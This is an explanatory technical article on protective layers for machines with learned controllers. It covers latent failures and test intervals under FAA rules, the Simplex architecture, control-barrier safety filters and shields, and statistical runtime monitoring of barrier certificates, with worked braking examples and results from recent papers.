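Aircraft makers can't rely on each airline to choose sensible test intervals, so the regulator makes the intervals part of the design's approval. Under the FAA's 2024 rule, a latent failure is "significant" if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more other failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures as far as practical and minimise how long any remaining ones stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions even with the latent failure present, because the design then doesn't depend on finding it.

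The numerical limit is in section 25.1309(b)(5). It applies only where two failures together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

- Further fault tolerance is impractical.
- With one latent failure already present, the average probability of catastrophe from later failures is still "remote", meaning that an individual aircraft is not expected to suffer it in its lifetime, although a few in the fleet might.
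- The probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with the same active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The third condition prevents an acceptable average from hiding aircraft at high risk. Suppose one aircraft in ten carries a certain latent failure, and the second failure that would cause a catastrophe has a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of occurring each hour. The average chance of catastrophe across the fleet is then 10<sup>-9</sup> an hour, which engineers conventionally accept, but a tenth of the fleet is flying one failure away from disaster. The third condition reduces that share to one in a thousand.

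It also determines the test interval. If engineers use the probability of a hidden failure at the end of the interval, *λT* must not exceed 0.001. The heated vessel's trip, with 2×10<sup>-6</sup> hidden failures an hour, would need a test every 500 hours (about three weeks) instead of every year.

The FAA first proposed the 1/1000 limit for all significant latent failures, except where impractical. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even to a failure that matters only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and moved the general limit into its guidance as one way to comply. As a result, the binding limit does not directly cover a failed integrity monitor, which usually contributes to a catastrophe only as the third failure, after the controller and the protective layer. The duty to minimise the time a failure stays hidden still applies to the monitor.

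Section 25.1309(e) requires manufacturers to include certain maintenance tasks, called "certification maintenance requirements", in the airworthiness limitations. Manufacturers already used such inspections, but earlier regulations did not require them. Airbus suggested that the rule refer to detecting failure conditions instead of preventing them. The FAA kept "prevent" because finding a latent failure in time stops a dangerous combination of failures from developing.

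### The harm that tests do

Testing can also make machines less safe. Tests wear out parts, give technicians opportunities to leave something disabled, and take the layer out of service while they run. The first two happened at Salem and Buncefield, and the third is why the formula for the best test interval doesn't give an interval of one day.

The evidence supports objections to some tests, but not to testing in general. Salem's weekly exercise of the shunt device added wear to the breaker without checking the automatic trip. The NRC had Salem reduce this exercise to once a month, but kept the monthly tests of the undervoltage device and added a test before any startup if staff had not done one within the previous week. Less testing would probably not have saved the device at Cook, which failed after about 75 operations. A force test at Cook also showed that the second breaker was weak,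 even though it had just worked in a real trip.

Less frequent testing would not have done much to prevent the Buncefield accident either, because one test that left the lever unsecured was enough to disable the switch. Design and procedural changes, such as the pin and the independent check, address this kind of error far better than a longer interval between tests.

Time in bypass is easier to control, though the bypass needs tests too. To test a reactor-trip breaker during operation, staff first close a bypass breaker around it, so that opening the tested breaker doesn't shut down the reactor. If a real demand comes during the test, the bypass breaker has to open as well. After Salem, the NRC wanted the bypass breakers tested at every refuelling, and the plant chose to test them every six months. In 1983, the NRC also required test intervals at all plants to account for factors including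 wear, operator errors and reduced redundancy during tests.

### False alarms

A monitor can also weaken protection by raising too many alarms. Suppose the heated vessel's monitor gives one false alarm a year. At the rates used earlier, faults that the monitor can detect occur in the trip only about once every 63 years, so about 98% of its alarms are false. An operator who silences alarms without investigating will almost always be right, and will therefore learn to keep doing it.

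If the monitor stops the vessel instead of sounding an alarm, the plant loses a batch at each false detection, and the operators have a reason to bypass the protection. If they respond to one false stop a year by disabling the trip for two weeks, the trip is unavailable 3.8% of the time. That is more than four times the downtime that hidden failures cause with yearly tests and no monitor.

There is less direct evidence of how often operators do this. The pilot who expected a false pull-up to make colleagues switch off Auto GCAS was predicting, not describing something that had happened. In a related case at Buncefield, the COMAH Competent Authority found that supervisors used the gauge's alarms as routine signals for controlling the filling, and sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm or even the "high-high" one. The site also kept the tank in use for about three months in 2004 knowing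 that its previous high-level switch did not work, and ran another busy petrol tank without one for at least nine months. These lapses show how easily a site can get used to running without its last protection, although false alarms did not cause them.

The opposite habit also causes problems. Before the Salem failures, operators did not generally trip the reactor by hand when the alarm panel showed a reason for a trip, and their procedure did not tell them to. The NRC then required them to trip it immediately on a clear indication, without first evaluating the state of the plant. To limit false trips, the utility proposed that an indication should count as clear only if the alarm panel agreed with a separate status panel, which operators could read in a few seconds to see whether the dangerous condition still existed. The heated vessel's operators could make a similar check if the monitor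 displayed the two pressure readings side by side whenever it raised an alarm about them.

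## How rule-based layers overrule a learned controller

The heated vessel's trip only compares one number with a fixed limit. A moving machine needs a more elaborate rule because the danger depends on several quantities at once. For example, a vehicle whose learned controller sets its acceleration may encounter a lorry stopped in its lane 50 m ahead. At 5 m/s the vehicle has plenty of room to stop, but at 30 m/s it can no longer avoid a collision.

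A vehicle that brakes at a rate *a* from a speed *v* covers a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. It also covers *vt* during the delay *t* between the measurement and the moment the brakes take hold. The distance it needs is therefore

*D* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt*

At 20 m/s, with brakes that give 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.4 s, the stopping distance is 41 m, made up of 33 m of braking and 8 m travelled during the delay. A protective layer must therefore act while the lorry is still 41 m away.

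Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety limit now from a smaller set, the *recoverable* states, in which the machine can also avoid breaking one later. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the lorry, the vehicle has hit nothing, but no command can prevent the collision. The layer has to keep the vehicle in a recoverable state. To do this, the Simplex architecture hands control to a backup controller, a safety filter adjusts the command, and a shield rules out dangerous actions in advance.

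### Switching to a backup controller

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, trace the Simplex architecture to a 2001 article by Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs the high-performance controller with a simple backup controller, which for this vehicle just brakes as hard as it can. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, a short program runs at every control step:

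1. It takes as inputs the current state (here distance and speed) and the learned controller's proposed command.
2. It uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state one step later if that command goes ahead.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could still recover from the predicted state.
4. If so, it outputs the learned controller's command unchanged. If not, it outputs the backup controller's command.

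Suppose the program runs every tenth of a second while the learned controller holds the speed at 20 m/s, so the vehicle travels 2 m per step. At 44 m, one more step would leave 42 m, which is above the exact requirement of 41.3 m, so the learned controller keeps control. At 43 m, one more step would leave only 41 m, so the vehicle brakes at once. The backup controller therefore always takes over in a state from which it can recover.

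Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, give a computer-checked proof of this argument that treats the untrusted controller as a black box. It requires three things:

- The machine starts in a safe state.
- Between two checks, the untrusted controller cannot take the machine past the point of recovery.
- Once the backup controller takes over, it keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

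The drone examples still assume a top speed, because without one no fixed margin would cover the distance a drone could travel between checks. In one example, working through the proof revealed an upper limit on the time between checks.

For the vehicle, a formula gives the recoverable states. For more complicated machines, engineers can compute these states in advance, or the layer can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. Simulation avoids a difficult calculation beforehand but needs more computing during operation, and its errors grow as it predicts further ahead. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation also allows the backup controller to be unverified, because if that controller fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

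Underestimating the recoverable set is safe, but it makes the layer take over too early. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design backup controllers that maximize this set and recover within a deadline. They argue that existing designs in effect guarantee only eventual recovery, from a small set of states.

The layer also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the immediate danger has passed, the learned controller may soon return to the limit, and control can alternate rapidly between the learned and backup controllers. This "chatter" wears out actuators and makes the ride rough. A *latched* design avoids it by leaving the backup controller in charge until a separate condition holds, such as the vehicle having stopped.

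### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the learned controller's command that keeps the machine safe. At each step it solves this optimisation problem:

*u*<sub>act</sub> = the *u* in *U* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the state of the machine.
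- *u*<sub>des</sub> is the learned controller's command, *u* is any candidate command, and *u*<sub>act</sub> is the one that the filter sends to the actuators.
- *U* is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
- *f* and *g* are the model of the machine, whose state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*.
- *h* is the *control barrier function*, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside.
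- ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*, so the first term of the condition is the rate at which *h* changes under the command *u*.
- *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, which limits how fast the machine may approach the edge.

At the edge of the safe set, where *h* is zero, the condition forbids any command that would make *h* fall. Well inside the set, it allows *h* to fall quickly, so the filter usually doesn't change the command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, researchers first developed barrier functions to verify systems and later used them to constrain commands during operation.

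For the vehicle, let *d* be the distance to the lorry and *u* the acceleration, and leave out the delay for simplicity. A suitable barrier function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/12, the distance left over after full braking at 6 m/s². It changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/6. If *α*(*h*) is simply *h* per second, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 6*h*/*v* − 6

At 20 m/s this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the lorry | Highest acceleration allowed |
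|---|---|
| 60 m | +2 m/s² |
| 50 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | −6 m/s² |

If the learned controller holds a constant speed, the filter starts braking gently at about 53 m, whereas a Simplex layer would wait and then brake fully. Halving *α* would make the filter start at 73 m and brake even more gently. A fixed margin of 8 m for the delay would add 8 m to each distance. As long as *h* is not negative and the brakes actually deliver 6 m/s², full braking meets the condition, so the problem has a solution.

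Hobbs and colleagues say these filters eliminate chatter, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of the filters because small fluctuations near the edge can switch the constraint on and off. Both effects seem possible. In this example, a 1 m error in the measured distance changes the allowed acceleration by only 0.3 m/s², but it could switch a Simplex layer between no braking and full braking. A steeper *α* would make the filter more sensitive to the error.

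The calculation is easy when the command enters the model linearly, as it does here. Otherwise, there may be no guarantee of when it will finish, and the filter needs a fallback. The filter in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) tests 129 candidate commands at each step and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. If none is acceptable, it applies a recovery command.

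### Computing the allowed actions in advance

A shield moves most of the calculation to the design stage. The term is common in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error and could do damage while it learns. Engineers first build a model with a finite number of states and actions, including the probability of each next state. A program then calculates the risk of each action in each state, meaning the lowest achievable probability of later reaching an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. During operation, it checks the proposed action against the current state and outputs either that action or an allowed replacement.

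Suppose the vehicle chooses an action every half second. If it holds its speed at 20 m/s, it travels 10 m before the next choice. When the lorry is 50 m away, that would leave 40 m, less than the 41 m the vehicle needs, so the shield blocks the action. The shield allows it at 60 m, because 50 m would remain.

The model can also include uncertainty about the brakes. If there is a 1% chance that they give only 4 m/s², the vehicle may need 58 m to stop, and holding its speed at 60 m has a risk of 1%. A threshold of 0.01 just allows this, but 0.001 makes the vehicle slow down earlier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same two thresholds in a small simulated world with slippery ground beside lava. Its software generates the model automatically and calculates the risks. The threshold determines the minimum distance that the resulting shield keeps between the learner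 and the lava.

A threshold on single actions doesn't limit the total risk. A vehicle that takes an independent 1% risk on each of 100 approaches has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

Checking a proposed action takes little time. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a shield that does part of its work during operation still handled more than 700 queries a second in the most demanding cases. Model size is a harder limit, because a machine described by ten quantities, each divided into 100 steps, has 10<sup>20</sup> states.

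### A rule that works and still fails

Now suppose the brakes have worn and give only 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 58 m to stop: 8 m during the delay and 50 m of braking. The Simplex layer still acts at 41 m, as its rule requires, so the vehicle hits the lorry at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h.

The safety filter does somewhat better because it starts braking earlier. If the worn brakes still follow gentle commands but can't exceed 4 m/s², the filter's condition eventually requires more braking than the vehicle can deliver, and the vehicle hits the lorry at about 7 m/s. A shield with the 0.001 threshold would avoid the collision, but only because its designers included weak brakes in the model.

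The layer executes its rule correctly in each case. An integrity monitor like the one in an electronic throttle would detect no fault, because the 6 m/s² assumption is part of the specification.

Sahin and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulations of a full-size car. Their filter keeps the car between the edges of a track and relies on an assumed value for the grip of the tyres on the road. They tried 81 combinations of assumed and true grip, with 30 runs each. When the two values matched, every run stayed on the track. With an assumed grip of 0.92 and a true grip of 0.72, 73% of the runs left it. Errors of up to about 0.10 did no harm. (Thirty clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 10%.)

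Assuming too little grip caused almost as many failures as assuming too much. With a true grip of 0.92, 43% of the runs failed when the assumed value was 0.20 too high, and 40% failed when it was 0.20 too low. In the braking example, designing for the weakest brakes is always safe, if inconvenient. But a car in a bend also has to steer by the right amount, and commands suited to a slippery road can take it off a dry one.

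The filter also intervened less often as the assumed grip rose, from 92% of control steps at the most cautious setting to 60% at the most optimistic. An operator who watched only the number of interventions might therefore mistake the effect of a dangerous assumption for an improvement in the controller.

### What the layers take for granted

All three designs depend on an accurate state estimate, a correct model, prompt action and control of the actuators. A Simplex layer also depends on its backup controller. A safety filter may not need a backup controller in theory, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the filter's requirements, along with fresh state estimates and justified bounds on their errors. A shield needs a safe action to remain available in every state the machine can reach.

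Component tests can check part of each assumption before the vehicle is on the road:

| Assumption | What a component test can check | What only operation can show |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimate is accurate and recent | Sensor error against a known target, age of the readings | Errors in fog or glare, or with unfamiliar objects |
| The model matches the machine and its surroundings | Maximum braking force on the day of the test | Grip of the road, wear since the test, behaviour of other drivers |
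| The command takes effect in time | Computing time and brake delay under a test load | Delays under combinations of load that nobody foresaw |
| The layer controls the actuators | Whether its command overrides the learned controller's | Unforeseen conflicts with other systems that use the brakes |
| The backup works | Whether it takes over in a simulated demand and stops the vehicle | Whether stopping is safe in the traffic at that moment |

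Worn brakes and a slippery road can both reduce braking to 4 m/s², but they call for different checks. Worn brakes are a hidden failure of the protective layer, because the layer depends on them, and a hard stop on a test track would reveal them. A slippery road lowers the layer's hazard coverage without damaging any component, so the same test on a dry track would not detect the problem.

Normal driving provides limited evidence of how hard the brakes can stop the car. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² looks the same whether the brakes can reach 6 m/s² or only 4. Passing a small monitoring current through a trip coil has the same limitation, since it does not show that the full trip would work. Engineers therefore need either occasional hard stops or indirect evidence of grip and wear. Statistical checks such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) can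 raise an alarm when incoming data no longer fit the layer's assumptions.

A camera or radar rarely determines the state exactly, so the state estimate can be wrong even when no component has failed. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) therefore gives the shield a range of probabilities for what the sensors will report in each state. It finds that the best type of shield depends on how informative the observations are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that engineers write down the sensor quality, delays and operating conditions that each component assumes. A component should report "unknown" or "degraded" when those assumptions no longer hold, so that the layer doesn't treat a doubtful reading as fact.

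Control of the actuators is harder to guarantee when a machine has several protective layers. Hobbs and colleagues discuss aircraft with separate layers for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. If the ground and airspace layers act at once, the aircraft may have to pull away from the ground first and enter forbidden airspace. A single integrated layer can choose a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it takes much more money and time.

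A layer with adjustable limits also assumes that the controller can't move them. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) consider an aircraft in which automation assists a pilot and the layer keeps the pilot's workload within bounds. If the layer derives these bounds from the assisted flight, faulty automation changes both the flight and the bounds, so the layer may keep accepting the faulty commands. Uzun and Yildiz instead derive the bounds from a model of the pilot flying alone, which prevented them from drifting in F-16 simulations with four kinds of unsafe assistance. Their layer can always switch the automation off, so it always has a way to keep the workload within bounds, provided the pilot can fly the aircraft unaided.

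Because component tests can't confirm every assumption, a cautious design adds other protection behind the rule-based layer. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation under a safety filter. The test aircraft has its own safety trips, which disconnect both the network and the filter if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions. A safety pilot can take over at any time.

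### Tests with faults and learned controllers

Jäger and colleagues tested a Simplex layer on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They created faults by reversing the main controller's steering command, so the robot turned away from the path. Every 0.05 s, the layer predicted where the robot would be if the command continued, and switched to a backup controller if no backup could recover from that position.

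In a simulation that used the same equations as the layer, looking one step ahead was enough. The robot stayed within 0.982 m of its path in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same rule let it stray more than 11 m. Adding up the results for three curvatures and three choices of backup gives these totals:

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation | Interventions | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
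| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The layer's equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Looking further ahead compensated for these omissions by making the layer act earlier. But Jäger and colleagues found the necessary margin by experiment, so the original proof does not cover it, and a heavier load or wet pavement might require a different margin. At 0.50 s, the robot stayed within the limit with either backup alone. All three violations occurred when the layer with two backups switched directly to the faster one.

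They then replaced the main controller with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver and set the look-ahead to 0.60 s, between the 0.50 s that had sometimes failed and the 0.75 s that had always worked. In three runs on an urban test track, the layer intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. These results are encouraging, but three runs without deliberate faults provide little evidence about rare errors.

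The layer's decisions took 0.028 ms on average. The slowest of more than 81,000 took 4.13 ms, still well within the 50 ms control period. A timing guarantee has to cover the slowest possible decision, and measurements alone can't establish how long that would take. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports an average of 2 ms per step for fixed cruise-control policies and their filter together, measured on a test computer rather than a car's hardware. The filter uses emergency braking as a fallback, but according to the paper, the example does not establish that this fallback keeps the car safe.

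Some recent layers contain learned parts. *FAITH* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a learned safety filter. An unfiltered controller had a safety rate of 21.5% in one test, while controllers trained with a fixed version of the filter reached 99.98% in one environment and 100% in another. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield learns its model from experience. In most of the environments tested, it had about as many safety violations as a shield given the true model. These methods help when nobody can write an accurate model, but they weaken the main argument for a separate layer, which is that it stays simple and unchanged while the controller learns.

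Sahin and colleagues describe their filter as uncertified because a neural network supplies its barrier function. On a real car, the filter kept a professional driver on the track even though the driver was trying to leave it. It also worked when the assumed grip differed from the true value of 0.92 by up to 0.12. Larger errors caused failures in simulation and have not been tested on the car. Neither the driver nor the conventional program that drove the other laps was a learned controller, so the tests show how the filter handles bad commands but not how often a learned controller would issue them.

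### Unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the controller's own command would have kept the machine safe. The number of interventions doesn't show how many were unnecessary. For example, Sahin and colleagues' filter changed the professional driver's commands 84% of the time, but the driver was trying to leave the track. To judge whether an intervention was necessary, evaluators must work out what would have happened without it, which is much easier in simulation than on the road.

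Some interventions are clearly unnecessary. During one test, Jäger and colleagues' layer took over for a single control step because the planning software had redrawn the path with a sudden bend, although the robot was in no danger. The researchers had already made the layer estimate the path's curvature from a longer stretch of path to reduce false interventions from noise, but a longer stretch can hide a sharp bend.

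Larger safety margins also reduce performance. If the vehicle's designers assume a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² to allow for wear, the Simplex layer acts at 58 m instead of 41 m. A learned controller that has good brakes and plans to start braking at 50 m would stop in time, but the layer would overrule it on every approach. Measuring the brakes regularly allows a smaller margin, so better testing can reduce unnecessary interventions as well as accidents.

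Measured performance losses are often modest when the filter's assumptions are right. In simulation, Sahin and colleagues' general-purpose filter made the car 0.7% to 2% slower than filters built for each level of grip. Allowing for a 10% error in the assumed grip reduced speed by about another 3% on unfamiliar tracks at the normal grip. The paper on adaptive shielding observes that the loss can be larger when risky behaviour brings more reward. It also found that the first update of the shield's model usually changed the allowed actions a great deal, and that the controller's performance recovered as it adapted. *FAITH* similarly reports that controllers earned less reward when their training ignored how the filter changes commands.

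Sharing information between the controller and the layer can also reduce interventions. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the layer uses lane information from the learned part of a simulated car to determine that an apparent obstacle is outside the car's lane. The layer then often eases off the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. But this makes the layer depend on the component it is meant to guard against, so its designers have to show that wrong lane information can't make it ignore a real obstacle.

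## Detecting that the layer's assumptions no longer hold

The vehicle with worn brakes hits the lorry even though every part of its protective layer works as specified. To catch such a failure, an integrity monitor has to compare the designers' assumptions with how the machine moves. If the layer's model predicts that a brake command will decelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² and it decelerates at only 2 m/s², the model is wrong, even when there is no lorry ahead.

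A monitor of this kind checks whether the layer's model still matches the vehicle and the road, regardless of how well the learned controller drives. It should raise an alarm as the brakes wear out, even if the controller is driving well and nothing dangerous has happened. Bad driving on a road that matches the model is no reason for an alarm, because the layer overrules the controller as intended.

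Bumps, gusts and measurement errors make individual readings differ from the model's predictions even when the model is right. The monitor therefore needs a rule for deciding when the deviations are too large or too frequent to be due to chance, and it has to apply that rule at every step while the machine runs.

### What a barrier certificate requires

Some layers rest on a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* of the machine's state that bounds the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. (Its scale runs the opposite way to the function *h* in a safety filter, which is positive in safe states.) It has to meet three conditions:

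- *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 in every state *x*.
- *B*(*x*) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state *x*, the expected value of *B* one step later is at most *B*(*x*).

If all three hold, the probability that a machine starting in state *x*<sub>0</sub> ever leaves the safe region is at most *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>). Suppose *B* starts at 0.02. For the machine to leave, *B* must reach 1, fifty times its starting value. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average can grow fiftyfold in at most one run in fifty, because otherwise its average would have risen.

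Cao, Wu and colleagues, in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give an example in which the system's state is a single number, *x*. At each step *x* changes to (0.5 + 1.5*ξ*)*x*(1 − *x*²), where *ξ* is a random number between −1 and 1. The safe region is −1 < *x* < 1, and the certificate is *B* = *x*². The average of (0.5 + 1.5*ξ*)² is exactly 1, so the expected next value of *B* is *x*²(1 − *x*²)², which is never more than *x*² in the safe region. The chance of leaving the safe region from *x* = 0.2 is therefore at most 0.2² = 0.04.

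Suppose the surroundings become rougher, so that 1.5 becomes 1.8. The average of the squared factor rises to 1.33, and from *x* = 0.2 the expected value of *B* rises from 0.04 to 0.049. The third condition fails, so the proof of safety no longer applies. A system can remain safe after its certificate fails, however, and in this example *x* still can't leave the safe region because its largest possible next value is 0.89.

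Designers can build the first two conditions into *B*. The third depends on how the machine behaves in service, so it can stop holding. If *B* is a neural network trained on samples, the third condition may never have held everywhere.

### Turning single steps into evidence

Let *δ* be the change in *B* over one step. A single rise proves nothing, since *B* may go up by chance under a valid certificate. The monitor therefore converts each change into an evidence factor

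*E* = 1 + *λδ*

where the stake *λ* ≥ 0 depends only on earlier measurements. It multiplies the factors into a running product that starts at 1:

*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *E*<sub>1</sub> × *E*<sub>2</sub> × … × *E*<sub>*t*</sub>

*M* behaves like the money of a gambler who bets at each step that *B* will rise. If the certificate is valid, the game is fair at best, and no way of choosing the stakes makes the money grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how often it can grow large by luck:

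P(*M* ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

The monitor raises its alarm when *M* reaches 1/*α*, so the chance of any false alarm during a run is at most *α*. An ordinary significance test repeated at every step would raise false alarms far more often than its nominal rate.

With *α* = 0.05, the alarm sounds when *M* reaches 20. If *M* starts at 1 and grows by 10% a step, this takes 32 steps, since 1.1<sup>31</sup> is 19.2 and 1.1<sup>32</sup> is 21.1. Lowering *α* to 0.01 raises the threshold to 100 and delays the alarm to step 49.

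Whether 32 steps is soon enough depends on where *B* starts. The stake can't exceed 1/*B*, because *B* might fall to zero in one step and a larger stake would then make *M* negative. Suppose *B* climbs by 10% a step and the monitor always uses this largest stake, so that *M* grows as fast as *B*. If *B* starts at 0.02, it has reached 0.42 when the alarm comes, and ten steps later it passes 1, at which point the machine could leave the safe region. If *B* starts at 0.1, it passes 1 at step 25, seven steps before the alarm. No other stake would do better on a path that only climbs. A certificate that starts at 0.1 allows up to one run in ten to leave, so a single run straight to the edge isn't enough evidence to reject it at the 5% level.

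The choice of stakes matters a great deal when *B* both rises and falls along a path. Cao and colleagues raise the stake when recent changes in *B* have been mostly upward and set it to zero when they have been mostly downward. They give older changes less weight, because an early fall would otherwise hide a later rise. In one test, they disturbed a simulated oscillator after 100 steps, which made its certificate invalid. With the adaptive stake, 80% of the starting states produced alarms in more than 5% of their runs, compared with 18% when the stake was always at its largest. Both rules have the same bound on false alarms.

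### A robot arm with injected faults

Cao and colleagues also tried the monitor on a simulated robot arm. Its controller was a large pretrained neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The safe region was a box around the workspace. For each task, the researchers trained a barrier function on 20 fault-free runs.

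They then injected six faults. Three rotated the commanded horizontal movement by 90°, 137° or 180°. A fourth combined the 90° rotation with a dead zone, in which small commands had no effect. The last two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. They ran each task with each fault from ten starting positions, for a total of 180 runs. An alarm set the arm's motion command to zero and locked its joint brakes.

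The arm left the safe region in 83 runs without the stop and in 19 with it. The number of completed tasks hardly changed, at 12 without the stop and 10 with it (about 6% either way), because a stopped arm makes no progress on its task. Completions rose to 101 only after the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the controller's commands.

These results come from an "impatient" threshold, which starts low and rises during the run. That makes early alarms easier but weakens the false-alarm bound from 10% to about 27%. The researchers also tried a constant threshold and a "patient" one that starts high:

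| Threshold on *M* during the run | Bound on false alarms | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The constant threshold raised nearly as many alarms as the impatient one but let twice as many arms leave the box, mostly because its alarms came later. In one run with the wine bottle, the impatient monitor raised its alarm at step 154. Without a stop, the arm left the box at step 206, 2.6 seconds later. In other runs, with the stronger push or the larger rotations, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps. This was less than two seconds, too short for the evidence to build up.

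At least 54 of the 137 alarms occurred in runs that would have stayed inside the box anyway. No run with the 10-newton push left the box, yet half of these runs triggered an alarm, and the stops prevented two tasks from being completed. The push had changed how the arm moved, so statistically these are not false alarms, though an operator might still see them that way.

The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault, although the arm failed its task in four of them. This is correct behaviour for a monitor of assumptions, because the arm's motion in those four runs was still consistent with the certificate's assumptions.

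The simulator supplied 134 exact quantities, such as joint angles and the positions of objects. A real arm would have to estimate many of these from camera images. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses that case, in which the monitor must infer distances and speeds from pixels and allow for errors in its estimates.

### Certificates for other machines and goals

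Much of the delay comes from randomness. If a machine moves predictably, a single step can show that a condition has failed. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitored a learned certificate for a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Their monitor used successive states, a tenth of a second apart, to estimate how fast the certificate's value was changing, then compared that rate with the required one.

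The drone stayed outside the unsafe region 94% of the time, but its certificate met the rate condition only 45% of the time. An alarm at every violation would have sounded for more than half the flight, usually with no collision. The violations were more useful as training data, and retraining on them raised the two figures to 99% and 91%, though Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the retrained controller.

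Barrier certificates belong to a larger family, supermartingale certificates, which can also prove that a machine will reach a goal or stabilize. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) apply the betting test to the whole family. They compared a monitor that weights all past steps equally when learning its stakes with one that gives more weight to steps taken from similar states. Both had a false-alarm bound of 5%. The table gives the number of alarms in 50 runs and, where at least half the runs raised an alarm, the median delay, measured in observations.

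| Change to the simulated system | All past steps equal | Similar states count more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller 5% too weak | 19 | 16 |
| Linear controller 20% too weak | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |
| Building with 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building with 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |

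In the building and the tanks, the certificate's condition fails in some states but holds on average over the run, so pooling all the steps hides the violation completely. The weak controller, by contrast, violates the condition at every observation, but a 5% loss is so small relative to the random fluctuations that each monitor missed it in most runs.

### Models of the surroundings

The monitor can compare the probabilities in a shield's model with what happens. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score each prediction, for example with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The monitor outputs a range for the average score, and with high probability the range is correct at every step.

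A user can give more weight to the transitions that matter most for safety. For example, if the safety proof relies on a set of safe states that the machine can never leave, one observed exit from that set counts for much more than an ordinary unexpected transition.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average score can miss a systematic error. In its example, a robot moves along a line of cells. In the model, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. A wind that the model leaves out changes the probability of moving as intended to 0.95 for moves to the right and 0.55 for moves to the left.

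A correct model would have an average Brier score of 0.375. With the wind, the average is 0.175 for moves to the right and 0.575 for moves to the left. If the robot moves in each direction equally often, the overall average is still 0.375, and the monitor does not detect the problem however long it runs.

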